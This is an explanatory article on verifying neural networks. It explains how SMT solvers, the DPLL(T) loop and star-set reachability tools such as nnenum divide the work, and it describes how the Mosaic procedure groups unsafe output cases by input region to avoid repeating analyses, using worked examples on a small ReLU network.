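# Combining SMT solvers with reachability analysis to verify neural networks

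## What do an SMT solver and a reachability tool each contribute?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only a finite number of inputs. The difference matters a great deal for a network that advises pilots on how to avoid other aircraft, for example, because it should never recommend a manoeuvre that leads to a collision, even in situations that no one tested.

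An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether any values make a logical formula over numbers or other data true. A reachability tool computes which outputs a neural network can produce from a set of inputs. Their strengths are nearly opposite, and researchers have tried several ways of combining them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents one of these, a procedure called Mosaic designed for networks that control vehicles and aircraft.

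### Networks, properties and queries

A feedforward network is a stack of layers without loops, in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f; the layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Ax + b is affine, meaning it only multiplies the inputs by constants and adds constants. In a ReLU network, every activation function is either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is "on" when the input to its ReLU is positive and "off" otherwise. If every activation function were the identity, the whole network would be a single affine function and would be easy to verify.

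A very small network from Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, is enough to illustrate most of what follows. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

```
x3 = ReLU(-0.5*x1 + 0.5*x2 + 1)
x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
x5 = -x3 + x4 - 1
```

The input x1 ranges over [-1, 1] and x2 over [-2, 2]. At the point x1 = -1, x2 = 2, the inputs to the two ReLUs are 2.5 and 0, so x3 = 2.5, x4 = 0, and the output x5 is -3.5.

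A property of a network usually has the form "if the inputs satisfy this condition, then the outputs satisfy that one". For the small network, one such property is that x5 ≤ 0 for every input in the stated ranges. Verification programs work with the negation. A verification query is a formula that describes unsafe behaviour, so the query for this property is

```
-1 <= x1 <= 1  and  -2 <= x2 <= 2  and  x5 > 0
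```

together with the three equations of the network. If no input satisfies the query, the query is unsatisfiable and the network is safe. An input that does satisfy it is a counterexample. The convention takes some getting used to, because "unsatisfiable" is the good news. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these programs, follows it too: according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the competition's specification files define counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that none exists. The opposite property, that x5 > 0 on the same inputs, is false for the small network, and the point (-1, 2) is a counterexample to it.

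A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe. It is complete if it never reports a violation that does not exist and always reaches an answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that returned "unknown" for every network would be sound. Terminology varies across the field. PyRAT's developers use "correct" for the guarantee that computed output bounds contain every real output. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that the literature often calls constraint-solving methods "complete" and set-based methods "approximate". The second label doesn't always fit, because some set-based tools are complete for ReLU networks.

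### How an SMT solver divides the work

SMT solvers build on SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Given (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p, where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", a SAT solver returns the assignment p = false, q = true. Given p ∧ ¬p, it reports that no assignment works. The SAT problem is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time on some formulas, but modern solvers can solve many large formulas from industry.

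Safety requirements are about quantities, which true/false variables cannot express. An SMT formula therefore contains atoms, that is, single constraints such as x1 ≤ 0 that are either true or false once the numbers have values. Replacing each atom with a true/false variable gives the formula's Boolean skeleton. Tinelli (2024), in *Combining Theory Solvers with SAT solvers*, uses this example, in which ⇒ means "implies":

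```
formula:   (x < 0  ∨  (x + y < 1  ∧  ¬(x < 0)))  ⇒  y < 0
skeleton:  (p1     ∨  (p2         ∧  ¬p1))       ⇒  p3
```

The atom x < 0 occurs twice and receives the same variable both times, but the rest of its meaning is lost. A SAT solver that works on a skeleton could set both "x < 0" and "x > 1" to true, since they are represented by two unrelated variables.

A theory solver is the module of an SMT solver that interprets the atoms. It checks whether a set of atoms and negated atoms can hold together. In real arithmetic, for example, linear programming can decide this for linear constraints. Theory solvers accept only conjunctions, which are constraints that must all hold, with no "or" between them. A solver could rewrite any formula in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives that are each a conjunction, and check them one by one, but the list can be too long. A formula with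 thirty independent two-way choices has 2^30 alternatives, more than a billion. Another option is to translate the whole formula into true/false variables in advance, but Tinelli observes that this "eager" approach tends not to scale well. Most current solvers, including Z3 and cvc5, are "lazy": a SAT solver searches the skeleton and calls the theory solver along the way.

### The DPLL(T) loop

The standard form of this cooperation is DPLL(T), where DPLL is the 1961 SAT procedure of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and T stands for the theory. The loop works on clauses, which are lists of atoms or negated atoms joined by "or", and every clause must be true.

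1. The SAT solver decides: it picks an atom that has no truth value yet and assigns one on trial.
2. It propagates. If every member of a clause but one is already false, the remaining member has to be true, and the solver assigns that value without a trial.
3. The theory solver checks whether actual numbers can satisfy all the atoms assigned so far.
4. If no such numbers exist, the theory solver returns a set of atoms that clash. From these the SMT solver learns a conflict clause, a new constraint that rules out the same combination for the rest of the search.
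5. The SAT solver backtracks. It erases recent decisions up to a point where the new clause forces a different value, and resumes with propagation.

The loop ends with "satisfiable" when every clause is true and the theory solver accepts the assignment. It ends with "unsatisfiable" when a conflict remains and no decision is left to undo. Clause learning came later than the original procedure and accounts for much of the speed of modern solvers, since one conflict can rule out a large part of the search space.

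Bjørner and Nachmanson, in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*, work through a formula with three atoms:

```
(x > 0  ∨  y > 0)  ∧  x + y < 0
```

The atom x + y < 0 is alone in its clause, so propagation makes it true. Suppose the SAT solver then decides that x > 0 is true, which satisfies the other clause, and then that y > 0 is true. This assignment satisfies the skeleton, but the theory solver rejects it because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum. It returns the conflict clause ¬(x > 0) ∨ ¬(y > 0). (The full clause also contains ¬(x + y < 0), which can be dropped because x + y < 0 is true in every solution.) The SAT solver undoes its last decision, and since x > 0 is still true, the learned clause forces y > 0 to be false. The theory solver accepts this assignment, which is satisfied by, for example, x = 1 and y = -2.

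That run ends in "satisfiable", but in verification the desired outcome is "unsatisfiable". An example from Tinelli shows how the loop reaches it. The formula combines three conditions on equality between terms: g(a) = c, c ≠ d, and either f(g(a)) ≠ f(c) or g(a) = d. The SAT solver first proposes f(g(a)) ≠ f(c). The theory solver rejects this because g(a) = c forces f(g(a)) and f(c) to be equal. The SAT solver then has to propose g(a) = d, which the theory solver also rejects because g(a) would equal both c and d, although c ≠ d. The two learned clauses now rule out both alternatives, so the SAT solver finds no assignment and the formula is unsatisfiable. This proof needed two theory solver calls that ended in a conflict, and a realistic formula may need many thousands.

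### What the loop expects of a theory solver

Because the loop calls the theory solver so often, the solver should be incremental as well as correct. Tinelli recommends checking partial assignments as they grow, rather than waiting until every atom has a value, because this exposes contradictions early. Each call then adds only an atom or two to the previous one, and a good theory solver reuses its earlier work.

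Backtracking should also take little computation, since the loop withdraws atoms about as often as it adds them. Z3's linear arithmetic solver achieves this by keeping a fixed system of equations and changing only the lower and upper bounds on the variables. Adding an atom tightens a bound, and withdrawing the atom restores the old bound.

Explanations of conflicts should be short. In Tinelli's example, the clause learned from the first failure mentions three atoms, including c = d, which had nothing to do with the contradiction. That clause excludes two of the sixteen possible assignments to the example's four atoms, while a clause with only the two relevant atoms would exclude four. Each irrelevant atom halves the number of assignments the clause excludes, so on a formula with a hundred atoms the difference between a good explanation and a poor one can be very large.

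Finally, a theory solver should propagate. In the three-atom formula above, x > 0 and x + y < 0 together imply that y > 0 is false. If the theory solver reports this as soon as x > 0 becomes true, the SAT solver never tries setting y > 0 to true. Bjørner and Nachmanson also let a theory solver propose a new case split. Every conflict clause the theory solver returns must follow from the formula and the theory. Otherwise, the clause could exclude a genuine solution, which in verification might be the counterexample.

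### What a reachability tool takes and returns

A reachability tool takes a network and a set of inputs, such as a box with a range for each input or, more generally, a region with flat sides. It propagates the whole set through the network layer by layer and returns the reachable set, or a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the returned set does not overlap the unsafe outputs, the network is safe on those inputs. For the small network, simple interval arithmetic gives x3 between 0 and 2.5 and x4 between 0 and 2, so x5 lies between -3.5 and 1. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove the property, since they include positive outputs. The exact range of x5 is -3.5 to -0.5, which proves it. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats x3 and x4 as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. The tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe balance precision against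 computation in different ways. CORA encloses the outputs in zonotopes, which are symmetric regions that require little computation. nnenum and NNV use star sets, a more flexible representation of regions with flat sides, and NNV can switch from approximate to exact analysis when the approximation is too coarse to settle a query.

Because these tools work this way, they accept only queries of a restricted form. Teuber and colleagues call a query normalized if it consists of a conjunction of constraints on the inputs together with a disjunction of conjunctions that may mention outputs. Such a query describes one region of inputs and lists the ways in which the outputs could be bad. They call it linear if no atom multiplies variables with each other. A conjunction of linear input constraints describes a single flat-sided region, which the tool uses as its starting point. Each bad outcome on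 the list is also a flat-sided region, and linear programming can test whether the reachable set touches it. Flat-sided regions cannot represent a curved boundary exactly, and an "or" among the input conditions means that there is no single starting region. The competition does allow specifications with several alternative input regions, but a tool can treat those as separate runs.

Most tools read their queries in VNN-LIB, a shared file format modelled on the one that SMT solvers use. Its current version is 2.0, whose release Matthew Daggitt announced on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. In that version the query for the small network looks like this, below an opening line that states the version:

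```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -2.0) (<= X[1] 2.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
```

The restriction to linear normalized queries comes from the tools rather than from the VNN-LIB format, which keeps the network in a separate file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives a grammar in which "and" and "or" nest freely and variables may multiply each other, and it states that version 1.0 already offered the same connectives and arithmetic. Version 2.0 makes the tools' limits explicit by defining named fragments of the language and a standard way for a tool to report what it supports, so developers can adopt the new format without adding nonlinear arithmetic. The transition is recent. VNN-COMP listed both versions as benchmark formats in its programme for January 2026,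 and Roy and colleagues wrote in May that that year's competition would include benchmarks in the new version.

Requirements that come from physics rarely arrive in normalized form. Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their running example. A network reads the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and returns an acceleration a between full braking, -B, and full acceleration, A. From a proof about the motion of the two cars they derive a rule for safe behaviour. The network may always brake fully. It may choose a = 0 if a condition C0 on the situation holds, and any permitted acceleration if a further condition C1 holds. The rule matters only inside a set of states, here Inv, that a car which obeys the rule never leaves. The query for a violation is then

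```
Inv  ∧  ¬( a = -B  ∨  (a = 0 ∧ C0)  ∨  (-B ≤ a ≤ A ∧ C1) )
```

This formula is nonlinear because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the conditions contain products of variables. It is also not normalized, because it mixes constraints on the situation with constraints on the acceleration inside nested alternatives. Even if C0 and C1 counted as single atoms, multiplying out the part after Inv would give eighteen conjunctions. Half of these are contradictory, since no acceleration is both below -B and above 0. An SMT solver discards them by arithmetic on a single variable, without analyzing the network. A reachability tool cannot produce the conjunctions on its own.

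### Why neither is enough alone

Could an SMT solver simply do the whole job? A ReLU is easy to write as a formula. If z is the number that enters the neuron and y the number that leaves it, then either z > 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. The network becomes a collection of such alternatives, and DPLL(T) can in principle search through them. For the small network there are four combinations:

| x3 | x4 | Formula for x5 | Largest x5 on the permitted inputs |
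|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 - 3 | -0.5, at (1, 2) |
| on | off | 0.5·x1 - 0.5·x2 - 2 | below -1 |
| off | off | -1 | -1 |
| off | on | none: no permitted input does this | none |

In each possible case, x5 is an affine function of the inputs and stays below zero, so the property holds. The difficulty is that each ReLU doubles the number of cases. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues examined have six hidden layers of 45 neurons, which gives 270 ReLUs and 2^270 cases, a number with 82 digits. Nearly all of these cases are impossible for any input, but a solver still has to rule them out.

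Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Duong and colleagues credit to Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early solver designed for networks. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, but every known method for finding one, or for proving that none exists, needs exponential time in the worst case. This applies to exact reachability tools as much as to SMT solvers. The practical difference is how often the worst case occurs. A general SMT solver treats each neuron as another "or" in the formula, and Duong and colleagues report that this direct approach does not scale to large networks. A reachability tool uses the geometry of the input region from the start, so it never explores combinations of neuron states that the region rules out. With an approximation, it can often handle many neurons without splitting on any of them.

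Combining the two makes sense because SMT solvers are good at logical structure, reachability tools are good at large networks, and each is weak where the other is strong. Real specifications involve both difficulties. The collision-avoidance queries contained up to 112 distinct atoms, nested up to nine levels deep, in addition to the 270 ReLUs. The obvious arrangement is to leave the DPLL(T) loop unchanged and use the reachability tool as its theory solver, so that the SAT solver proposes combinations of atoms and the tool checks each one against the network.

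## Why is it costly to analyse the same inputs twice?

In that arrangement, every combination of atoms that involves the network's outputs starts a new run of the reachability tool. Many of these combinations put the same constraints on the inputs and differ only in what they require of the outputs, so the tool repeatedly propagates the same set of inputs through the same layers. How much computation this wastes depends on which steps take the tool the most time. The waste can be described fairly precisely for tools based on star sets, such as nnenum, on which Teuber and colleagues built their implementation of Mosaic.

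### Star sets and affine layers

A star set, or star, consists of a centre plus all combinations of some basis vectors whose coefficients obey linear constraints. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, define it by a centre c, basis vectors v1 to vm and a predicate P:

```
star = { c + a1*v1 + ... + am*vm   for all a1, ..., am that satisfy P }
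P:     C*a <= d
```

The predicate is a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients a1 to am. A star can represent any bounded convex region with flat sides. For the small network, the input box is the star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and predicate -1 ≤ a1 ≤ 1, -2 ≤ a2 ≤ 2, so a1 and a2 are the inputs x1 and x2.

An affine layer turns a point x into Wx + b. Applied to a star, it moves the centre to Wc + b, replaces each basis vector v with Wv, and leaves the predicate alone. In the small network, the weights and biases in front of the two ReLUs are

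```
W = [ -0.5   0.5 ]      b = [  1 ]
    [  1     1   ]          [ -1 ]
```

so the new star has centre (1, -1) and basis vectors (-0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1), with the same limits on a1 and a2 as before. The result is exact, and it takes only matrix multiplication. A tool that stored the region as inequalities on its own coordinates would have to derive new inequalities at every layer, which is expensive. Tran and colleagues report that their exact algorithm ran more than 70 times faster than an earlier method of that kind, and the tool paper *NNV* (2020) attributes the advantage to the way stars handle affine maps and intersections.

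The coefficients also mean the same thing in every layer. If part of an output star is unsafe, the constraints on a1 and a2 that define that part also define exactly which inputs cause the violation. Tran and colleagues use this to construct the complete set of counterexamples rather than a single one.

### Where a ReLU splits a star

A ReLU is harder to handle because it is affine only on each side of zero. The tool processes one neuron at a time. If the neuron's input is positive throughout the star, the ReLU changes nothing. If it is negative throughout, the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero, which is also an affine map. If the input takes both signs within the star, exact analysis splits the star in two. One part gains the constraint that the input is at least zero and is otherwise unchanged. The other part gains the opposite constraint, and the neuron's coordinate is set to zero.

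To find out which of these applies, the tool needs the smallest and largest values of the coordinate on the star. In *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) write these bounds as a minimization and a maximization over the predicate. Each is a linear program, an optimization of a linear function under linear constraints. Exact analysis spends much of its time solving these programs, because they arise again for each neuron and each star.

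A star's bounds have a closed-form solution when its predicate contains only an interval for each coefficient. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls such a star a zonotope. The small network's star is still a zonotope before the ReLUs are applied. The first neuron's input is 1 - 0.5·a1 + 0.5·a2, so it lies within 0.5·1 + 0.5·2 = 1.5 of its central value 1, between -0.5 and 2.5. The second neuron's input lies between -4 and 2. Both ranges contain zero, so each neuron could need a split.

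Splitting on the first neuron adds 1 - 0.5·a1 + 0.5·a2 ≥ 0 to one part and the opposite inequality to the other. Neither predicate is a box any longer, so exact bounds now require linear programs. In the part where the first neuron is on, the second neuron's input still ranges from -4 to 2, and the star splits again. In the part where the first neuron is off, the second neuron's input is at most -1, so no split is necessary. (Tran and colleagues' published algorithm computes the bounds once per layer, before any splitting. It would split here anyway and produce an empty star.) Three stars remain, and the output layer maps them to the following values of x5:

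| x3 | x4 | Range of x5 |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | -3.5 to -0.5 |
| on | off | -3.5 to -1 |
| off | off | -1 |

Their union runs from -3.5 to -0.5, which is the network's exact output range.

### How many regions there can be

Each finished star corresponds to an activation region, a set of inputs on which every ReLU stays on or stays off. Tran and colleagues prove that exact analysis of a network with N ReLUs can produce up to 2^N stars. The tool then solves a feasibility problem for each star, checking whether any coefficients satisfy a list of linear constraints. If the input star has p constraints on m coefficients and the safety specification has s constraints, each problem has up to N + p + s constraints on m coefficients. Each problem is therefore small, but there can be so many that the analysis takes a lot of computation.

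Real networks usually produce far fewer stars than the worst case, partly because of geometry. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N - 1)/2 pieces. A hidden layer of 45 neurons therefore has at most 1,036 activation regions, far fewer than the 2^45 (about 35 trillion) combinations of neurons being on or off. Each further layer can cut every piece again, and additional inputs raise the limit steeply, so the number can still become very large in a deep network. A smaller input region helps reduce the number because more neurons keep the same sign throughout it.

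Tran and colleagues found that their exact algorithm was on average about 19 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a widely used set of collision-avoidance networks. This speedup relied on a multi-core machine, where different cores can process different stars. Antal and colleagues extend the method from ReLU to all piecewise linear activation functions by splitting the star once for each linear piece, and they also allow unbounded input sets.

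### Trading precision for fewer splits

Over-approximation avoids splitting by accepting a reachable set that is somewhat too large. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The exact graph of the ReLU on this interval has a kink at zero. Tran and colleagues replace the graph with the smallest triangle that contains it, so the neuron's output y only has to satisfy

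```
y >= 0
y >= z
y <= u*(z - l)/(u - l)
```

The tool adds y to the star as a new coefficient, adds these three constraints, and continues with a single star. For N neurons, the final star gains at most N coefficients and 3N constraints. These larger linear programs take longer to solve than the original ones, but their size grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas the number of exact stars can double with every neuron.

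According to Antal and colleagues, no convex approximation that treats each neuron separately can be tighter than this triangle. It still loses information, because it includes combinations of neuron outputs that no input produces. On the full input box of the small network, the triangle rule gives x5 between -3.5 and 0. Interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 1, and the true maximum is -0.5. The triangle rule therefore proves without any splits that x5 never exceeds 0, but it can't prove that x5 stays below -0.1.

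Other set-based methods give up more precision to gain speed. Zonotope methods enclose the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram, and some others use a triangle with only one of the two lower constraints. On ACAS Xu, Tran and colleagues found that their approximate algorithm was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex, even without parallel processing, and proved many properties that the two looser approximations could not. They reimplemented both looser methods in their own tool, so the comparison is better evidence about the approximations than about the original programs.

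An approximate analysis is sound but incomplete. When the enlarged set contains an unsafe output, the tool cannot determine whether the network can produce that output or whether the approximation added it. It then has to split at least some neurons or return "unknown".

### nnenum

nnenum, which Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed, combines the two kinds of analysis. Its description in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three types of zonotopes, the triangle approximation on stars, and parallel splitting of ReLUs. The approximations settle the easier parts of a query, and splitting keeps the tool complete where they fail. nnenum can also enumerate every counterexample region of a ReLU network, in time that grows as 2^N in the worst case, and Mosaic relies on this ability.

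The tool is no longer among the strongest general-purpose verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues rank it sixth of seven in 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank it eleventh of thirteen, with 489.3 points against 2,344.0 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. It runs on ordinary processors, while the leading tools use graphics processors to compute bounds for many subproblems at once. It also took part in only about half of the main-track benchmarks. Vibecheck, a newer tool from Bak's group, came second. It includes star sets among its techniques, but it also has a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

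The overall ranking poorly predicts performance on the small control networks that matter here. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, nnenum solved 183 of 186 instances, and the best three tools solved all of them. nnenum also solved every instance of two other benchmarks. Its start-up time of 0.9 seconds was the shortest of all participants, which is useful when another program calls it many times.

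The 58 answers that the organizers counted as incorrect, or as lacking a valid counterexample, are more worrying. One benchmark of sentence classifiers accounted for 54 of them, and ACAS Xu for only one. The count does not separate wrong verdicts from faulty counterexample files. It also applies to the 2026 version of nnenum, which is newer than the version used for Mosaic's published results.

### What one more output condition adds

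The exact algorithm for a layer takes a list of stars, a weight matrix and a bias vector. The tool uses the safety specification only after the last layer, when it adds the unsafe condition to the predicate of each finished star and checks whether any coefficients satisfy all the constraints. The finished stars therefore depend only on the network and the input set. To check a second output condition on the same inputs, the tool needs the same stars it has already computed.

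Suppose that propagating an input region costs T and produces r finished stars, and that testing one star against one output condition costs t. For k output conditions, the two ways of working cost

```
a separate run for each condition:   k*(T + r*t)  =  k*T + k*r*t
one run, then k tests on each star:   T + k*r*t
```

The number of tests is the same either way, so the entire difference is (k - 1)·T, the cost of repeating the propagation.

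For networks of realistic size, T is much larger than the cost of a round of tests. In the collision-avoidance networks that Teuber and colleagues studied, a star needs bounds for 270 neurons. Computing each bound by optimization would require solving up to 540 linear programs, two per neuron, in addition to the matrix multiplications. One test against an output condition requires solving one feasibility problem. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because stars that split late share the work of the early layers and because tools avoid linear programs where they can. Closed-form zonotope bounds settle the sign of many neurons, and NNV uses versions of Tran and colleagues' algorithms that minimize the number of linear programs. Even so, computing a star that has split twenty times takes far more work than testing it against an output condition.

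Specifications often have many unsafe cases for the same inputs. The same collision-avoidance networks, for example, choose among nine advisories by taking the one with the highest output. If several advisories would be dangerous in a given situation in the air, each adds at least one unsafe case of the form "this output is the largest", and all of these cases apply to the same inputs.

### Five calls or two

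The small network shows the effect with numbers that are easy to check. Suppose that the outputs which count as unsafe depend on the sign of x1:

```
( x1 <= 0  and  ( x5 >= 0  or  x5 <= -4 ) )
or
( x1 > 0   and  ( x5 >= 0  or  x5 <= -3  or  -0.4 <= x5 <= -0.2 ) )
```

The inputs otherwise range over the same box as before. The sign of x1 matters because the input (-1, 2) produces x5 = -3.5, which is permitted when x1 is negative but would be unsafe if x1 were positive.

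Cutting the box at x1 = 0 gives two input regions. For x1 ≤ 0 the first neuron is never off, except at the single point (0, -2), where its input is exactly zero. That leaves two activation regions with a positive area, one for each state of the second neuron. For x1 > 0 all three combinations from the full box occur. (A tool would normally include the boundary x1 = 0 in both regions, which makes no difference to the verdicts.)

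| Input region | Activation regions | Exact range of x5 | Unsafe cases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0 | 2 | from -3.5 to -1 | x5 ≥ 0; x5 ≤ -4 | safe |
| x1 > 0 | 3 | above -2.5, up to -0.5 | x5 ≥ 0; x5 ≤ -3; -0.4 ≤ x5 ≤ -0.2 | safe |

A solver that makes a separate reachability call for each unsafe case makes five calls. Two of these calls compute two activation regions each and the other three compute three each, for a total of 2·2 + 3·3 = 13 region computations. A solver that makes one call per input region, passing all of that region's unsafe cases together, makes two calls and needs 2 + 3 = 5 region computations. Both solvers reach the same verdict, and each tests a finished star against an unsafe case 13 times.

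The same count works for any specification that divides the inputs into regions. Let there be m input regions, and let region i have k_i unsafe cases and r_i activation regions:

| | One call per unsafe case | One call per input region |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability calls | k_1 + ... + k_m | m |
| Region computations | k_1·r_1 + ... + k_m·r_m | r_1 + ... + r_m |

The number of calls falls by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe cases per input region, which is 2.5 in the example. The number of region computations falls by a factor of 2.6 in the example, a similar average that gives more weight to regions where the network is complicated. The gain is therefore largest when the regions that are hardest to analyse also have the most unsafe cases. There is no gain if every region has only one unsafe case.

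Cutting the inputs into regions also creates extra work. A single call on the whole box would compute only three activation regions instead of five, because the cut at x1 = 0 splits two of them. This call would be possible here because a normalized query can include inputs in its list of bad outcomes, so the list could contain a condition like "x1 > 0 and x5 ≤ -3". But smaller regions are often easier for an approximate analysis. In the example, the first neuron needs no approximation when x1 ≤ 0.

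### When the output condition steers the analysis

The 13-to-5 comparison assumes that the tool computes the exact reachable set and checks the output condition only at the end. Many tools check the condition earlier to save work, and they lose part of the advantage. For instance, a tool may start with an approximate analysis and split neurons only if that analysis fails to exclude the unsafe outputs, so its work depends on the condition as well as the inputs.

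On the small network, the triangle rule gives x5 between -3.5 and -0.8 for x1 ≤ 0, which settles both unsafe cases without a split. For x1 > 0, it gives x5 between -2.6 and -0.2, which settles the cases x5 ≥ 0 and x5 ≤ -3 but not the case between -0.4 and -0.2. One split on the second neuron settles that case. If the neuron is off, x5 is at most -1. If it is on, the first neuron is always on too, so the analysis becomes exact and x5 is at most -0.5.

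Five separate calls now take five approximate propagations plus one for each of the two parts of the split region, or seven in total. Two grouped calls take two approximate propagations plus the same two for the parts, or four in total. The ratio drops from 2.6 to 1.75 because most of the repeated calls now take little computation.

In other tools, the output condition has even more influence. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, repeatedly encloses the set of inputs that could still be unsafe and narrows its search to that enclosure, according to Ladner and colleagues. Two output conditions may lead it to different parts of the same input region, in which case separate calls have less work in common. NNV tries approximations before exact analysis and stops as soon as it has verified the specification. A grouped call to such a tool has to continue until it has excluded its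 most difficult unsafe case, although it can still share whatever work the cases have in common.

When the network is unsafe, a tool that needs only one counterexample can also stop early, once it finds one, perhaps long before it has computed the whole reachable set. Mosaic gains less from this because it uses nnenum to enumerate all counterexample regions.

### Why DPLL(T) and DNNV produce the longer list

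DPLL(T) makes the five calls because its theory solver accepts only conjunctions. In the example, suppose the SAT solver first proposes x1 ≤ 0 together with x5 ≥ 0. The reachability tool propagates the left half of the box, finds no overlap with the unsafe outputs and reports a conflict. The solver learns the clause ¬(x1 ≤ 0) ∨ ¬(x5 ≥ 0), which rules out this pair of atoms but does not mention x5 ≤ -4. The SAT solver then proposes x1 ≤ 0 with x5 ≤ -4, and the tool propagates the left half of the box again. It could have decided this second call immediately from the range it computed in the first, -3.5 to -1. But a conflict clause records only which atoms clash, so the range is lost when the first call ends. Three more calls follow for x1 > 0.

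The usual remedies for an overworked theory solver do not help much here:

- A shorter explanation would cover more cases. The clause ¬(x5 ≥ 0) on its own is correct for this network and would exclude the case x5 ≥ 0 on both sides of the cut. To justify it, however, the tool would have to analyse x1 > 0 as well, and that additional call cancels the saving.
- Checking partial assignments early would simply cause more full runs, since the reachability tool starts from the input set every time.
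- Theory propagation comes closest to a solution. A theory solver that had computed the range from -3.5 to -1 could report at once that x1 ≤ 0 makes both x5 ≥ 0 and x5 ≤ -4 false. An off-the-shelf reachability tool has no means of doing so, because it receives one query and returns one verdict, without access to the other atoms in the formula.

DNNV, a framework that lets users state a property once and run many different verifiers on it, reaches the same list without a search. It converts one verification problem into a set of problems that are together equivalent to the original, each in a form the chosen verifier supports. *DNNV* (2021) calls this property reduction. One of its examples concerns a classifier of clothing images, where the property is that any image classified as a coat scores at least as high for "pullover" as for "sneaker". DNNV can rewrite this as a standard robustness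 problem. A verifier that supports only one type of property can therefore be used for many others.

For a property with several alternatives, this generality leads to repeated work. Teuber and colleagues describe DNNV's method as a simple expansion, which multiplies out the "and"s and "or"s until every unsafe case stands alone. On the example, the expansion produces the five conjunctions directly:

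```
x1 <= 0  and  x5 >= 0
x1 <= 0  and  x5 <= -4
x1 > 0   and  x5 >= 0
x1 > 0   and  x5 <= -3
x1 > 0   and  -0.4 <= x5 <= -0.2
```

A verifier that treats each line as a new problem propagates the left half of the box twice and the right half three times. Larger formulas can produce far longer lists. Teuber and colleagues give a figure of up to 39 trillion cases for their aircraft study. DPLL(T) avoids some of this growth because its learned clauses can exclude many combinations at once, but each remaining case still requires a full reachability call.

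Neither method uses the disjunction that a normalized query allows. The first two lines of the list differ only in their output condition, so a single query could contain both. The last three could be combined for the same reason.

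## How can a solver ask about each input region only once?

Mosaic builds these combined queries directly. Its SAT solver first finds a satisfiable combination of input constraints. It then holds those constraints fixed and collects every unsafe output case compatible with them. The reachability tool receives one query per input region, with all that region's unsafe cases in a single disjunction. Teuber and colleagues call each input region an azulejo, the Spanish and Portuguese word for a glazed tile. In their example, seven unsafe regions are spread over three input regions. DPLL(T) or an expansion like DNNV's would produce seven queries, while Mosaic produces three.

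### Which atoms define a tile

Standard DPLL(T) treats all atoms alike, but Mosaic labels each atom by whether it mentions only the network's inputs and whether it is linear. The cruise-control query contains all four resulting kinds of atom. In the table below, p is the distance to the car ahead, v is the relative speed, and a is the acceleration that the network outputs. The constants B and T are the strongest braking and the longest time between two control decisions.

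| Atom | Label | What Mosaic does with it |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 100 | linear, inputs only | uses it to bound a tile |
| a = 0 | linear, mentions an output | puts it in the tile's list of unsafe cases |
| p ≥ v²/(2B) | nonlinear, inputs only | sets it aside for an exact check |
| p + v·T + a·T²/2 > (v + a·T)²/(2B) | nonlinear, mentions an output | sets it aside for an exact check |

Only linear input atoms can bound a tile, because the reachability tool must start from a flat-sided region. An atom that mixes inputs and outputs, such as x5 > x1, goes into the list of unsafe cases, because the tool cannot use it until it has computed the network's outputs. The tool cannot process nonlinear atoms, so a separate step adds linear approximations of them to the query before the enumeration starts. The tiles then roughly follow the curved boundaries.

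### Two nested loops

The procedure takes a specification p and returns a list of queries:

```
Mosaic(p):
  queries = empty list
  while the SAT solver finds a model M of p's skeleton:
    if the atoms in M clash in real arithmetic:
      learn a conflict clause and continue
    tile  = the linear input-only atoms of M, with their signs
    cases = empty list
    while the SAT solver finds a model N that agrees with tile:
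      if the atoms in N clash in real arithmetic:
        learn a conflict clause and continue
      add N's remaining linear atoms to cases, as one conjunction
      block that conjunction until this tile is finished
    q_l = tile and (case 1 or case 2 or ...)
    q_n = every combination of atoms, including nonlinear ones,
          that makes p true together with q_l
    add the pair (q_l, q_n) to queries
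    remove the temporary clauses and block tile permanently
  return queries
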